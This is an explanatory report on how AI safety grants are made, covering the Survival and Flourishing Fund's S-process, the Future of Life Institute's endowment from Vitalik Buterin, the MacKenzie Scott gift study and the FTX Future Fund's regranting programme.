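A round begins with an open call for applications. Tallinn and the fund then choose the judges, called recommenders. In 2021 Tallinn looked for a range of views, mixed newcomers with past recommenders, and made part of the selection at random. Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest, and anyone with a serious conflict may answer questions about the applicant but may not fund it.

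Each recommender draws a curve for every application that looks promising, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each grant size. The curve slopes downwards because the first $100,000 may save a good researcher's job, while the fifth $100,000 may pay for something the group could do without. In 2021, three numbers defined the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. Recommenders also drew a curve for saving money for a later round.

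The software then spends each recommender's budget in small steps, always on the project whose next dollar that recommender values most. Suppose a single recommender has $400,000 for two projects. The first dollar is worth 10 points to project A and 6 points to project B. Each value falls by one point for every $50,000 the project receives, reaching 0 at $500,000 for A and $300,000 for B.

The software gives the first $200,000 to A because, until then, A's next dollar is worth more than B's first. At that point both are worth 6 points, so the software splits the remaining $200,000 evenly. A ends with $300,000 and B with $100,000, and another dollar would be worth 4 points at either. A recommender who gave all $400,000 to A would get about 8% less value.

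The recommenders meet several times, argue about the projects they disagree about most, and revise their curves. Tallinn decides last. He draws curves for the recommenders, much as they did for the projects, and gives larger budgets to those whose reasoning he trusts. He can see exactly which grants would result from giving a particular recommender another $1 million, and he can change the final amounts or keep his money.

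Habryka considers this last step the main attraction for a donor. He told Austin Chen of Manifund in 2026 that a rich person who sets up a foundation must hire staff and trust them with a fortune before seeing any results. In the S-process, a donor can plan to give $2 million, read the recommenders' reasoning, and then cut the sum to $200,000.

### Letting someone else pay

Recommenders take turns allocating money, and in 2021 they allocated $1,000 per turn. When one recommender funds a project, it moves further down everyone else's curve, so recommenders who like the same project share its cost. Each therefore has a reason to hold back and let the others pay.

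For example, suppose Ana and Ben direct $200,000 each. Both think project A is the best and needs $200,000. Ana's second choice is C and Ben's is B, and each of those projects could also use $200,000. If both are honest, each pays half of A's costs, and C and B get $100,000 each. But if Ana pretends to think little of A, her whole budget goes to C, and Ben pays for A alone and has nothing left for B. If Ben does the same, A gets nothing, although both rank it first.

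Tallinn's last move is the main check on this. According to Habryka, the funder is supposed to look for recommenders who rank a project low because they expect others to fund it, and can cut their budgets. Recommenders also don't know the final budgets when they draw their curves, so Ana cannot be sure that Ben will have enough money to fund A. Anyone who manipulates the process too openly may not receive another invitation.

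These checks work best against crude cheating. A low curve can reflect honest doubt as well as cheating, and a donor without time to study the projects may not be able to tell which. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who served as a recommender in 2021, believed that everyone in his round had tried to play fair. But he also saw plenty of chances to cheat, and was most tempted when someone else was about to fund a project he thought harmful.

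The process is also weak at blocking harmful projects. It favours projects that at least one recommender loves over projects that everybody quite likes. This protects unusual ideas, but in 2021 a recommender who thought a project dangerous had no more power to stop it than one who thought it useless, except by persuading the others. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse within a single fund. Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values visible to everyone. The fund now marks a grant with an asterisk if a recommender publicly rejects it. In 2025 a biotechnology company, Ovelle Bio, received a recommendation for $667,000 although at least two recommenders rejected it.

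### The 2025 round

The 2025 round was much larger than planned. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks: a main track, one on AI and fairness, and one on AI and freedom. The fund also created an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's curves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Judges | Recommenders | Planned | Recommended |
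|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 6 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom track | 3 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness track | 3 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Average of all curves | none | no figure | 3.58 |
| **Total** | **12** | **10–20** | **34.33** |

About $29 million of the total went to work on AI, by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

The three freedom recommenders directed nearly as much money as the six in the main track, and almost eight times as much as the three on fairness. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, so most of the freedom recommenders' money went to other projects. The tracks had evidently become a way to bring in more recommenders, and Tallinn much preferred some of them to others. The process therefore shares the work of finding good projects more widely than the power to fund them. Giving all twelve recommenders an equal vote would require the donor to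 give up the final decision.

Nine recommenders let the fund publish their names. Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh judged the main track. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman judged the fairness track, and Nell Watson and Mowshowitz judged the freedom track. Soares and Bourgon run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, which received the round's third-largest recommendation, $1.607 million.

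Under the conflict rule as it stood in 2021, neither man could have funded MIRI. The main track contributed only $46,000, and the freedom recommenders supplied the rest. If they judged MIRI on its merits, the rule worked as it should. But the rule cannot stop recommenders from favoring a fellow recommender's employer, and these ties are harder for outsiders to check because three recommenders are anonymous.

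More than a quarter of the money, $9.71 million, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the group raises money elsewhere. Each group chose its own matching rate. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000. Groups that accepted pledges got a boost in the simulation because their grants would bring in other money. Matching should make groups less dependent on Tallinn, but it also requires them to do more fundraising.

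### A recommender's account from 2021

Mowshowitz published a long account of the 2021 round, in which six recommenders distributed $9.6 million. It includes a list of ten things an applicant should do to get more money. He did not want applicants to behave this way, but published the list because secrecy would favour insiders, who already knew how the process worked.

Mowshowitz's first piece of advice was to apply, and his second was to ask for a lot, because a larger request can bring a larger grant under the standard curve. Suppose a recommender values a project's first dollar at 8 points, and the round runs out of money when the next dollar anywhere is worth 4. If the project says it can use $200,000, the straight line falls to 4 at $100,000, so it gets $100,000. If it claims it can use $400,000, the line falls half as fast and it gets $200,000, though its work is no better. Recommenders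 could bend the curve to correct for this, but he thought they never corrected enough. He regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians, and blamed the standard curve and the institute's modest request.

It also helped applicants to be easy to understand. A plan to publish policy papers looked like a recognised kind of good work even when nobody could say what the papers would change. More original projects fit no recognised category. Mowshowitz thought that the most valuable projects would probably fail, and that a record of small, visible successes impressed recommenders more than one brave failure.

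Knowing insiders helped applicants. Friends told them that the fund existed and what it looked for. Recommenders had no time to investigate every group, so they relied on what they or their acquaintances already thought of it. Projects with an effective altruist label got the benefit of the doubt. But being too close to an insider could hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's nonprofit, and believed this cost Lightcone money.

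He also advised applicants to avoid awkward associations. Some groups made recommenders uncomfortable because of things their staff had done or people they knew. Their caution kept out some bad actors, as any funder must, but a group could lose funding because one person complained loudly, and it might have no chance to respond to the complaint.

Mowshowitz concluded more broadly that effective altruism had largely captured the round. Tallinn's fund had no formal tie to the movement, but most of the money went to applications that carried the movement's name or the name of one of its organisations. Mowshowitz, who was not an effective altruist himself, praised the other recommenders as honest and hard-working, so if he was right, the capture happened without bad intent.

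He feared that money was going to people who were good at seeking money and power. He distrusted anyone who argued that the best way to help the world was to give more of either to people like themselves. He thought the round gave too much to other grantmaking funds, and he was horrified by two proposals to persuade company founders and rich heirs to pledge their fortunes. The other recommenders also rejected both proposals, but apparently because they thought the expected return was too low. Anyone with a new fortune, including Anthropic's staff, can expect similar proposals.

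Several readers disagreed. One argued that many entrepreneurs sensibly build up money and influence first because nobody will fund their best ideas until they have both. Another thought the dangers of seeking power were real but limited, and that a careful group could avoid them. Mowshowitz replied that even careful groups change as they pursue power, and that care can only reduce the damage. A third reader asked whether Lightcone, which Mowshowitz had praised for providing offices and free food to people doing useful work, was also a plan to support people like himself. Mowshowitz had admitted in the account that he was not objective about Lightcone.

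Two of the groups Mowshowitz had criticised also replied. A co-founder of the AI Objectives Institute, whose grant he had opposed, denied that it had a political agenda and thought it had explained itself badly. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war, had used an estimate of the yearly risk of such a war that did not fall as peaceful years passed. Some recommenders had doubted its honesty because it did not correct the estimate when someone pointed this out. ALLFED at first defended the figure, then spent hours discussing it with Mowshowitz and revised it. He concluded that its staff had misunderstood a difficult point in statistics. A busy recommender who had never spoken to them might have continued to think they were dishonest.

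The evidence for capture is suggestive but incomplete. Establishing whether recommenders favoured effective altruist groups would require knowing what share of the applications came from those groups and how good the other applications were. Mowshowitz found the applicants weak and had to invite a promising outsider, the Indian branch of the Emergent Ventures grant programme, to apply. This suggests that the network did much of its filtering before the recommenders saw any applications, by influencing who heard about the fund. More varied recommenders can't correct that unless more varied people apply. The fund has since publicly asked for suggestions of new recommenders, and in 2026 it added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

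### Why competing for grants wastes effort

The 2021 competition was mild in that one group's success took little from the others. Mowshowitz believed that any recommender in sole charge of the money would have returned much of it for lack of worthwhile projects. An applicant mostly had to convince someone that its project was better than nothing. By 2026, Mowshowitz would have liked his choices to get far more money than the round could offer. When money is that scarce, a grant to one applicant leaves less for the others.

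The Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, is a simple model of this situation. Each applicant spends some effort, measured in dollars, and gets a share of the prize equal to its share of the total effort. If an applicant spends x, the others together spend S, and the prize is V, the applicant receives Vx/(x + S). One more dollar of effort brings in VS/(x + S)², so the applicant keeps adding effort until this falls to one dollar. With n equal applicants, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

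For 200 applicants and $20 million, that comes to $99,500 each, or $19.9 million in all. Each applicant receives $100,000, for a net gain of $500. If everyone halved their effort, the grants would be the same and almost $10 million would be left for useful work. But then each applicant could gain by doing a little more than the rest, and effort would rise again.

Real applicants almost certainly waste much less than this. The model treats a grant as the applicant's personal income, but a nonprofit's director has to spend it on the project. If the director gets only 10 cents of personal benefit from each dollar, total effort drops to $1.99 million. The model also assumes that all applicants are equally good and that only effort counts. In practice, a famous group doesn't need to try as hard, and a group with no hope of winning may not bother. A small nonprofit also can't put unlimited hours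 into an application. Finally, the model counts even useful planning as waste.

More ordinary assumptions give a much smaller total. If each of the 200 applicants spends 40 hours on the forms, and an hour is worth $100, the total is $800,000, or 4% of the prize. This estimate leaves out less visible sacrifices, such as moving to the right city or dropping an odd but promising idea for one that funders recognise. Nobody records these, and they may outweigh the time spent on forms.

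Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modelled a more realistic contest in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2019). Researchers have ideas of differing quality, which the funder cannot see directly, so it ranks their written proposals and funds the best. Researchers with better ideas write stronger proposals, so the competition helps the funder choose. But when only a few can win, the effort that goes into all the proposals can be worth about as much as the research the programme funds. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, they may put in so much effort that science would be better off without the programme.

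Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery, in which the funder picks the good proposals and draws the winners from them at random. A simplified example shows why this can help. Suppose 200 researchers have ideas with values spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and the funder can pay for the best 20. The researcher who just misses the top 20 has an idea worth about $90,000 and would put in up to that much effort to win a grant. The winners must therefore put about $90,000 of effort into each proposal. Their ideas are worth $95,000 on average, so the gain is only $5,000 per grant.

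If the funder instead draws the 20 winners at random from the best 100 proposals, each has a one-in-five chance. The researcher who just misses the draw has an idea worth about $50,000. A one-in-five chance of funding it is worth $10,000, so a proposal good enough to enter the draw costs roughly that much to prepare. The funded ideas are worth less than before, at $75,000 on average. But the 100 proposals cost $1 million in total, or $50,000 per grant, which leaves a gain of $25,000 per grant, five times as much as before.

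The result depends on the ideas being fairly similar in value. If a few are worth a hundred times as much as the rest, a lottery will often miss them, and the ordinary competition can do better. Many AI safety donors think their field is like this. Some projects may also do harm, and a lottery that is easy to enter would attract many more applicants (in 2021 one group asked Tallinn's fund to pay for children's fly-fishing trips in Michigan). A lottery makes more sense for the middle of the list, where recommenders struggle to tell one decent project from another, than for the few projects that could matter most. It would also save time for the recommenders, who now have very little.

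### Nine minutes for each application

The Survival and Flourishing Fund said it planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including $14 million to $28 million in the main round. Applications grew from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. The fund expected each recommender to work for 30 hours, which leaves about nine minutes for each application if they do nothing else.

One recommender, Zach, published a harsh review, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before the round had finished. Zach described being asked to spend one hour glancing at nearly all the applications and scoring each from 0 to 4, which allows about 18 seconds per application. The whole job took far more than 30 hours. The software lost notes and made it hard to move between applications. The applications were so long that Zach probably read none of them in full, and many recommenders used AI summaries instead.

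Zach also thought that some curves did not reflect what recommenders believed. One experienced recommender had drawn every curve as if no project could use more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after Zach objected. A participant who may have been that recommender replied that the curves had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the review. Such mistakes matter because the software uses the curves to allocate grants even if they were drawn carelessly. Matching pledges were even harder to get right, and the fund explained the details only near the end.

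A reply on the fund's behalf corrected several points. Recommenders had to skim all 200 proposals but form an opinion on only 50, and could divide up the closer investigations. Even so, a recommender who spent one of their 30 hours skimming and the other 29 on those 50 proposals would have about 35 minutes for each and no time for meetings. The fund had recovered the lost notes from its records, and planned to interview recommenders and improve the software after the round.

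The application form has also drawn complaints. Chen, who applied for Manifund, called it the most complicated he had ever seen. The fund replied that a shorter form would bring in more careless applications, which would compete for attention with the serious ones. This is a fair argument, since any extra effort deters some people who aren't serious. But a long form works well as a filter only if it deters weak applicants more than strong ones. It may instead put off a good researcher with other options, while a practised fundraiser fills it in without trouble. The form for Lightcone Commons, Habryka's version for many donors, has only four required sections (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026).

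Despite all this, Zach judged the final grants moderately good and guessed that they achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Mowshowitz, a recommender again in 2026, agreed with Zach's specific criticisms but still viewed the process positively overall. Their agreement is good evidence that recommenders lacked time, but much weaker evidence about how many good projects they missed, since neither could measure the result.

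### Early grants and the dispute over advocacy

A round takes six to eight months, too long for a group about to run out of money. Such a group can seek a speculation grant from the fund's speculators, who have budgets for quick decisions. Most groups receive the money within a month of approval. The grant counts towards whatever amount the recommenders later decide. If a speculator gives a group $20,000 and the recommenders settle on $165,000, the group gets another $145,000. If they settle on less than $20,000, the group keeps the $20,000.

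Speculators have a reason to choose well because the fund refills their budgets according to how later recommenders judge their grants. A speculator who finds a good unknown group early can end up with more to give away. However, this also rewards speculators for guessing what those recommenders will like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes an earlier stage of the scheme, with about 20 volunteers and $10 million. The scheme now has about twice as many people.

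Speculators have also become gatekeepers. An application needs a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the main round. Recommenders can add other applications directly, but more than 95% of those they evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Applicants outside the network therefore usually have to persuade a speculator as well as the recommenders.

A dispute over these grants began in 2026. Habryka told Chen that the fund had suddenly blocked early grants to advocacy groups after more or less promising money to about 25 organisations. He estimated that between $3 million and $10 million was held up. Such groups had come to rely on quick payments. In the 2025 round, for example, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund received $285,000 of its $772,000 this way. Habryka said the decision was the main reason he built a rival system. He was therefore hardly a neutral source, but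 he had helped design the fund and knew it well.

He objected to another recent rule, under which a group could permanently lose its eligibility for publishing anything that seemed to encourage violence, even a joke by a fictional character. He feared that people would use such rules to attack political opponents and that applicants would censor themselves. Zach complained more mildly that new limits on advocacy had confused applicants and wasted recommenders' time.

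In its reply to Zach, the fund did not discuss the advocacy rules but pointed out that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so the early grants had clearly not stopped altogether. Another recommender wrote that the fund had asked for patience until it settled a final policy in September. The fund had some reason to be careful. Moskovitz's experience with the San Francisco district attorney shows how long the public can hold a donor responsible for political work, and a careless grant to an advocacy group could hurt every other group Tallinn funds.

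An advocacy group with two months of savings cannot wait until September for a policy. The S-process has many recommenders with different opinions, but this did not help these groups because the people who run the fund made the decision before the recommenders could disagree.

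## Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute

An advocacy group with a large endowment can act without waiting for any funder's policy. The Future of Life Institute gained such an endowment in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens that press reports valued at $665 million. Five people, including the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, had founded the institute in 2014 to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, especially AI. In 2020 it paid no salaries and spent $468,809, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, so the gift was worth about 1,400 times its spending that year.

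### What the tokens fetched

Buterin got the tokens for free from the creators of Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" that people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble. They sent him half of the supply to promote the coin, and he gave much of it away. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) describes a parallel gift of more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and other tokens, worth an estimated $1.2 billion on paper, to a Covid relief fund in India.

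The gift's value on paper was based on the coin's market price, which is what the latest buyer paid, often for a small amount. Someone who sells a large share of the supply soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept less. The institute recorded $670.5 million in contributions for 2021 and a loss of $123.6 million on assets it sold. If the whole loss came from Buterin's tokens, they sold for about $540 million. The filing does not separate the tokens from other assets, but that estimate is consistent with the $537 million the institute had at the end of the year, after spending $16 million.

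The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* record a further investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022. Most of the 2021 loss was unavoidable, since no buyer would have paid the full paper price. The 2022 loss came from holding a fortune in assets that could fall sharply, and it was more than three times what the institute spent in all of 2025. The largest measurable loss therefore came from investing, not from bad grants, which are the usual worry when people suddenly control a lot of money. Later gains may have recovered part of the loss.

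### Who controls the money

By the end of 2022 the institute had only $11.6 million. It had granted $372.7 million to other organisations that year, much of it to new ones that its own leaders run. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a list of grants taken from tax filings, includes $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, which has no connection with Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. Another $25 million established the Future of Life Foundation. According to Cause IQ, its president is Anthony Aguirre, who is also the institute's executive director.

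The remaining $185 million or so does not appear on Kindora's list. Blockchain.News' *Future of Life Institute's $368 Million Fund Allocation* repeats a claim by the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt that $368 million went to three organisations in December 2022, all governed by Tegmark, Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. The source is weak, but the sum is close to the institute's own total for the year, and those four people made up the Lightcone Foundation's board. A copy of the foundation's 2022 tax filing at Siviq shows that only one of the four counted as independent, that the president and treasurer (Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark) have a family relationship, and that no outside members elect the board.

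The auditors noted in the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 that a single donor had supplied 99% of the year's income. That donor was the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million. All other donors together gave about $37,000. On paper, the institute depends more on one donor than any group depends on Coefficient Giving, but in practice it is closer to being independent, because it shares leaders with the foundation.

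### What it has paid for

Spending grew slowly at first and then jumped. These figures, in millions of dollars, come from the 2025 audit and the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for the two years before (because of rounding, the columns may not add up exactly):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
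| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Everything else | 3.6 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| **Total** | **16.3** | **17.4** | **46.2** |

The Future of Life Institute handled the gift with restraint. Its payroll was still only $5 million four years later. If all of the $372.7 million had remained available and earned nothing, it would have covered eight years of total spending at the 2025 rate.

The grants are more varied than a specialist AI safety funder's would be. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* lists 2024 grants of $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risk, $365,000 for work with a Berkeley AI research centre, and $620,000 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war. The institute also runs fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers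 in AI safety, and it gave $161,865 to Good Ventures for a machine learning fellowship programme.

Some of the money went to projects close to the institute's leaders. The Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark founded to help people find reliable information, received $8.3 million in three grants on Kindora's list. A further $1.3 million went to Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity conservation project whose board includes Aguirre. An established funder with a narrower idea of AI safety would probably have turned both down. The grants might have filled a gap left by such funders or merely reflected the leaders' interests, and nobody has published an evaluation that would help to decide which.

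Spending on political work is harder to total, because it is spread over salaries, events, grants and publicity. The institute gave $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act, and its marketing budget grew sixfold between 2023 and 2025. The Daily Perspective's *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, describes a closed meeting in New Orleans where the institute brought together about 90 leaders from the left and the right, who learned who else was coming only when they arrived. A campaign to rein in AI grew out of the meeting.

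### The donor objects

In 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from this campaigning, writing that his gift did not mean he agreed with the institute's current political stance (CryptoPotato, *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*). He fears that big political campaigns about AI safety could end in authoritarian rule, or in a worldwide backlash as governments and companies fight for control of the technology.

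The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page calls the gift "unconditional", states that Buterin has no formal or informal role in the institute's decisions, and credits the money with helping to guarantee its independence. This settles that the institute is entitled to make those decisions, but the page does not address whether Buterin is right about the campaigns.

Both sides can be correct because the gift was unconditional. Buterin gave up the power to choose its purpose and to stop paying, but he remained associated with the work, and five years later he still had to explain that he did not endorse it. Dustin Moskovitz has the same problem with the San Francisco district attorney, although he can decline to renew a grant.

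A donor who wants to keep more control can restrict a gift to a specific purpose. US accounting rules require charities to record restricted money separately, and the institute held none at the end of 2025. Buterin could have limited his gift to technical research, for example, and left the institute to fund campaigns from other sources. But a restriction written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, might have prevented the institute from spending the money on whatever became most urgent later.

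A donor who pays in instalments keeps even more control. If a donor promises a research group $50 million in five equal yearly payments and loses confidence after two, the donor keeps $30 million. However, the group could never safely offer a researcher a five-year post, and its director has reason to wonder what the donor will think of every decision. Jack Lewars saw this kind of guessing among groups that depend on Coefficient Giving. A promise of two years' notice would reduce the problem, but the donor would have to pay for two more years of work they no longer believe in.

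### What the institute gained

Before the gift, the institute relied on the same sources as the rest of the field. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants, and the EA Forum lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It now refuses money from governments, big technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic. Such a rule benefits a group that wants to criticise AI companies, but few groups of the institute's former size could afford to follow it.

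The institute also has little reason to court donors. Its auditors recorded no fundraising activities in 2025, so it now does almost no courting itself. Some of that effort probably now comes from groups that want part of the $26.7 million the institute gives away in a year.

A financially independent charity misses the criticism it would hear if it had to ask for money. The institute raised between $2 million and $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019, but received only $21,898 in donations in 2022. It is unclear from the accounts whether donors left or the institute stopped asking. In 2025 it paid $470,826 in payroll costs to one of its directors and $333,185 in consulting fees to another. The auditors disclosed both payments and the institute has a conflict-of-interest policy, but no outside funder has the leverage to question them. Tallinn's seat on the board doesn't add an outside perspective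 either, since he already funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### The study of MacKenzie Scott's gifts

One case cannot show how large unconditional gifts usually turn out. The best systematic evidence concerns the gifts of MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon. She gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations in five years, with almost no conditions. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises donors, followed the recipients for three years. In its first survey, 277 of more than 700 organisations replied (Fortune, 2022). Its second went to 1,545 organisations (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds*, 2023).

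In the final round of *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) invited more than 1,900 recipients of Scott's gifts to take part and heard from 813. They also compared the tax filings of about 1,100 recipients with those of up to 1,666 nonprofits that had similar budgets, fields and sources of income but had received nothing from Scott.

Recipients of Scott's gifts had mostly avoided the problems critics expected, which were spending too fast, losing their other donors and then running out of money. Organisations that received a gift in 2020 had typically spent 60% of it by mid-2024. Only 7% said a funder had told them it was leaving because of Scott, while half found fundraising easier than before. About 28% expected at least some difficulty covering continuing costs once the money was gone, but only 7% expected a lot. Two years after the gift, recipients' expenses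 had grown by nearly 50%, against about 25% in the comparison group, and they held twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

The tax figures are the firmest evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. But an organisation that receives $5 million and saves half of it will have larger reserves whether or not it is well run. Scott's team also chose recipients for their stable finances, experienced leaders and evidence of results, so these organisations might have outgrown similar-looking nonprofits even without her money.

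The evidence on performance is weaker. Seventy per cent of leaders thought the gift significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission, and more than half of those who started new programmes called them very successful. These leaders were judging their own work and had just received what was often their largest gift. Those who had collected data had most often counted the people they served. The Center has received $10 million from Scott but paid for the study with other donors' money.

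More than half of the recipients did not reply, and the researchers could not check whether those with problems were less likely to respond. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that major problems were uncommon. Twenty organisations, about 2.5% of those that replied, reported a major problem with the gift. If the rate among those that did not reply were four times as high, at 10%, the overall rate would still be only about 7%. Slower damage is harder to rule out, and the report, as quoted by Fortune (2025), warns that a full understanding "could take decades".

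### How far this applies to AI safety

Scott's typical recipient had 50 staff and a budget of $7 million, and received a gift worth 77% of its annual budget. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is an established research group that receives roughly a year's funding after careful vetting. The study is encouraging for such groups, especially because recipients with budgets below $2.8 million reported no more trouble than larger ones. It has little bearing on a two-person group with no track record, and none of Scott's gifts was comparable to one that would cover 1,400 years of the recipient's current spending.

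Only 8% of the organisations in the survey did research. A homeless shelter can count the people it houses, but AI safety research has no measure that simple. Careful budgeting would keep a research group solvent, but it wouldn't make the group's work useful.

The survey's answers about the gifts also came from the people who received them. Judged by the same questions, the Future of Life Institute would probably count as a success, because it is financially secure, it has expanded, and its leaders believe in what they are doing. Buterin objects that they are doing something he considers dangerous, and a survey of recipients would never have revealed that objection.

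## The FTX Future Fund, February to November 2022

The FTX Future Fund was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried had started, and it lasted less than nine months. After November 2022, its grantees learned that when a donor goes bankrupt, its creditors can sometimes recover what it gave away. Vitalik Buterin, by contrast, could not take back his gift to the Future of Life Institute when he came to dislike how the institute used it.

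### A plan to give away up to $1 billion

In its launch announcement, the fund promised to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could distribute $1 billion. Coefficient Giving will reach that level in AI safety only in 2026, after a decade of experience. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, who had decided at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it away. Three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions.

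Four people ran the fund at first. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had been a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, a philosopher, had helped found effective altruism. The other two were Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit joined within months.

They wanted to learn how a few people could give away a lot of money, so they tried several methods at once. Anyone could apply during a three-week open call. Regrantors received budgets and found projects themselves. The staff also chose some grants directly. The fund's progress report on the EA Forum gives these totals for the period up to mid-June 2022, with money in millions of dollars (because of rounding, the columns may not add up exactly):

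| Method | Grants and investments | Money | Of which AI | AI share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 11 | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 5 | 19% |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | 73 | 5 | 7% |
| **Total** | **262** | **132** | **20** | **15%** |

AI was the third-largest funding area, behind effective altruism ($34 million) and biological and other catastrophes ($30 million). Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit, received $5 million. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for work on alignment theory. Smaller grants included up to $490,000 for a summer course in AI safety for as many as 100 students, up to $250,000 to repeat a well-known survey of AI experts, and $37,500 for the researcher Thomas Kwa. FTX also transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety during 2022, according to a court motion described in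 Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

In under four months, the fund committed about $33 million per member of its original four-person staff. That was more than twice the pace per investigator of Coefficient's technical AI safety team in 2025.

### What the open call found

The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69 of them, or 4%. It decided on most applications within about two weeks. A first reviewer scored each application out of ten. The fund accepted 18% of the roughly 340 that scored six or more, or about 61, so only about eight of the successful applications came from the other 1,360 or so. Either the first reviewers judged well, or their quick impressions settled most cases. When the fund launched, a reader had warned that a small team judging many short proposals quickly would rely on how eminent the applicants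 were.

The fund had hoped to attract company founders who cared about the long-term future but were outside its usual circles. Few applied. Most of the proposals it liked came from effective altruists or from people who already worked on the same problems.

This is weaker evidence against open calls than it looks, because three weeks is a short time for someone with a full-time job to hear about a fund and come up with a project. One reader, who followed both effective altruism and cryptocurrency, learned of the fund from a chance retweet in mid-April, after the deadline.

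### How regranting worked

The fund began regranting with 21 people it had invited. It then took suggestions and applications from the public, and by April it had more than 100 regrantors. Over 50 others could recommend grants but had no budgets of their own. According to its *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the fund wanted people with good judgement and varied contacts, and preferred those without easy access to money. It also chose participants partly at random, which helped avoid quarrels over who had been left out.

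Each regrantor had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. The fund's staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good their grants seemed, with a bonus if it later funded the same projects itself. Paying partly by volume could encourage careless spending, although there was no general rush to spend, since more than half the regrantors had made no grants by June.

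The best argument for regranting is that a regrantor may know about a person or project that the staff have never heard of. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to pay him to work on the subject full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a job at a law firm. Most of the regranted projects were new to the fund's staff, who thought them about as good as their other grants. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, although a fair comparison would also count the regrantors' and applicants' time.

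The staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion special weight. On this estimate, only about $6 million of the $31 million depended on the staff deferring to a regrantor. This suggests that little of the money was obviously wasted, but also that regrantors served more to find grants than to provide independent judgment. A donor who wants regranting to correct the staff's blind spots would have to accept more grants that the staff dislike.

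The number of regrantors also makes the money look more widely spread than it was. Eleven regrants of at least $500,000 totalled $23 million, while the 110 smallest totalled $2 million. Those eleven probably determined most of the programme's value or waste.

Having staff check every grant reduces the unilateralist's curse. If 100 independent regrantors each have a 5% chance of backing a given harmful project, at least one will almost certainly back it. But if staff stop nine out of ten such projects, the chance that a given one is funded falls to about 10%. The fund reported seeing few proposals that looked harmful, and admitted that its caution might have excluded some good ones.

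### Keeping the regrantors' names secret

The fund did not publish a list of regrantors. When a reader asked for one, with email addresses, others objected that applicants would overwhelm the regrantors and tailor proposals to them, for example by reading a regrantor's entire blog. A former grantmaker had told one reader that flattery was one reason for leaving the job.

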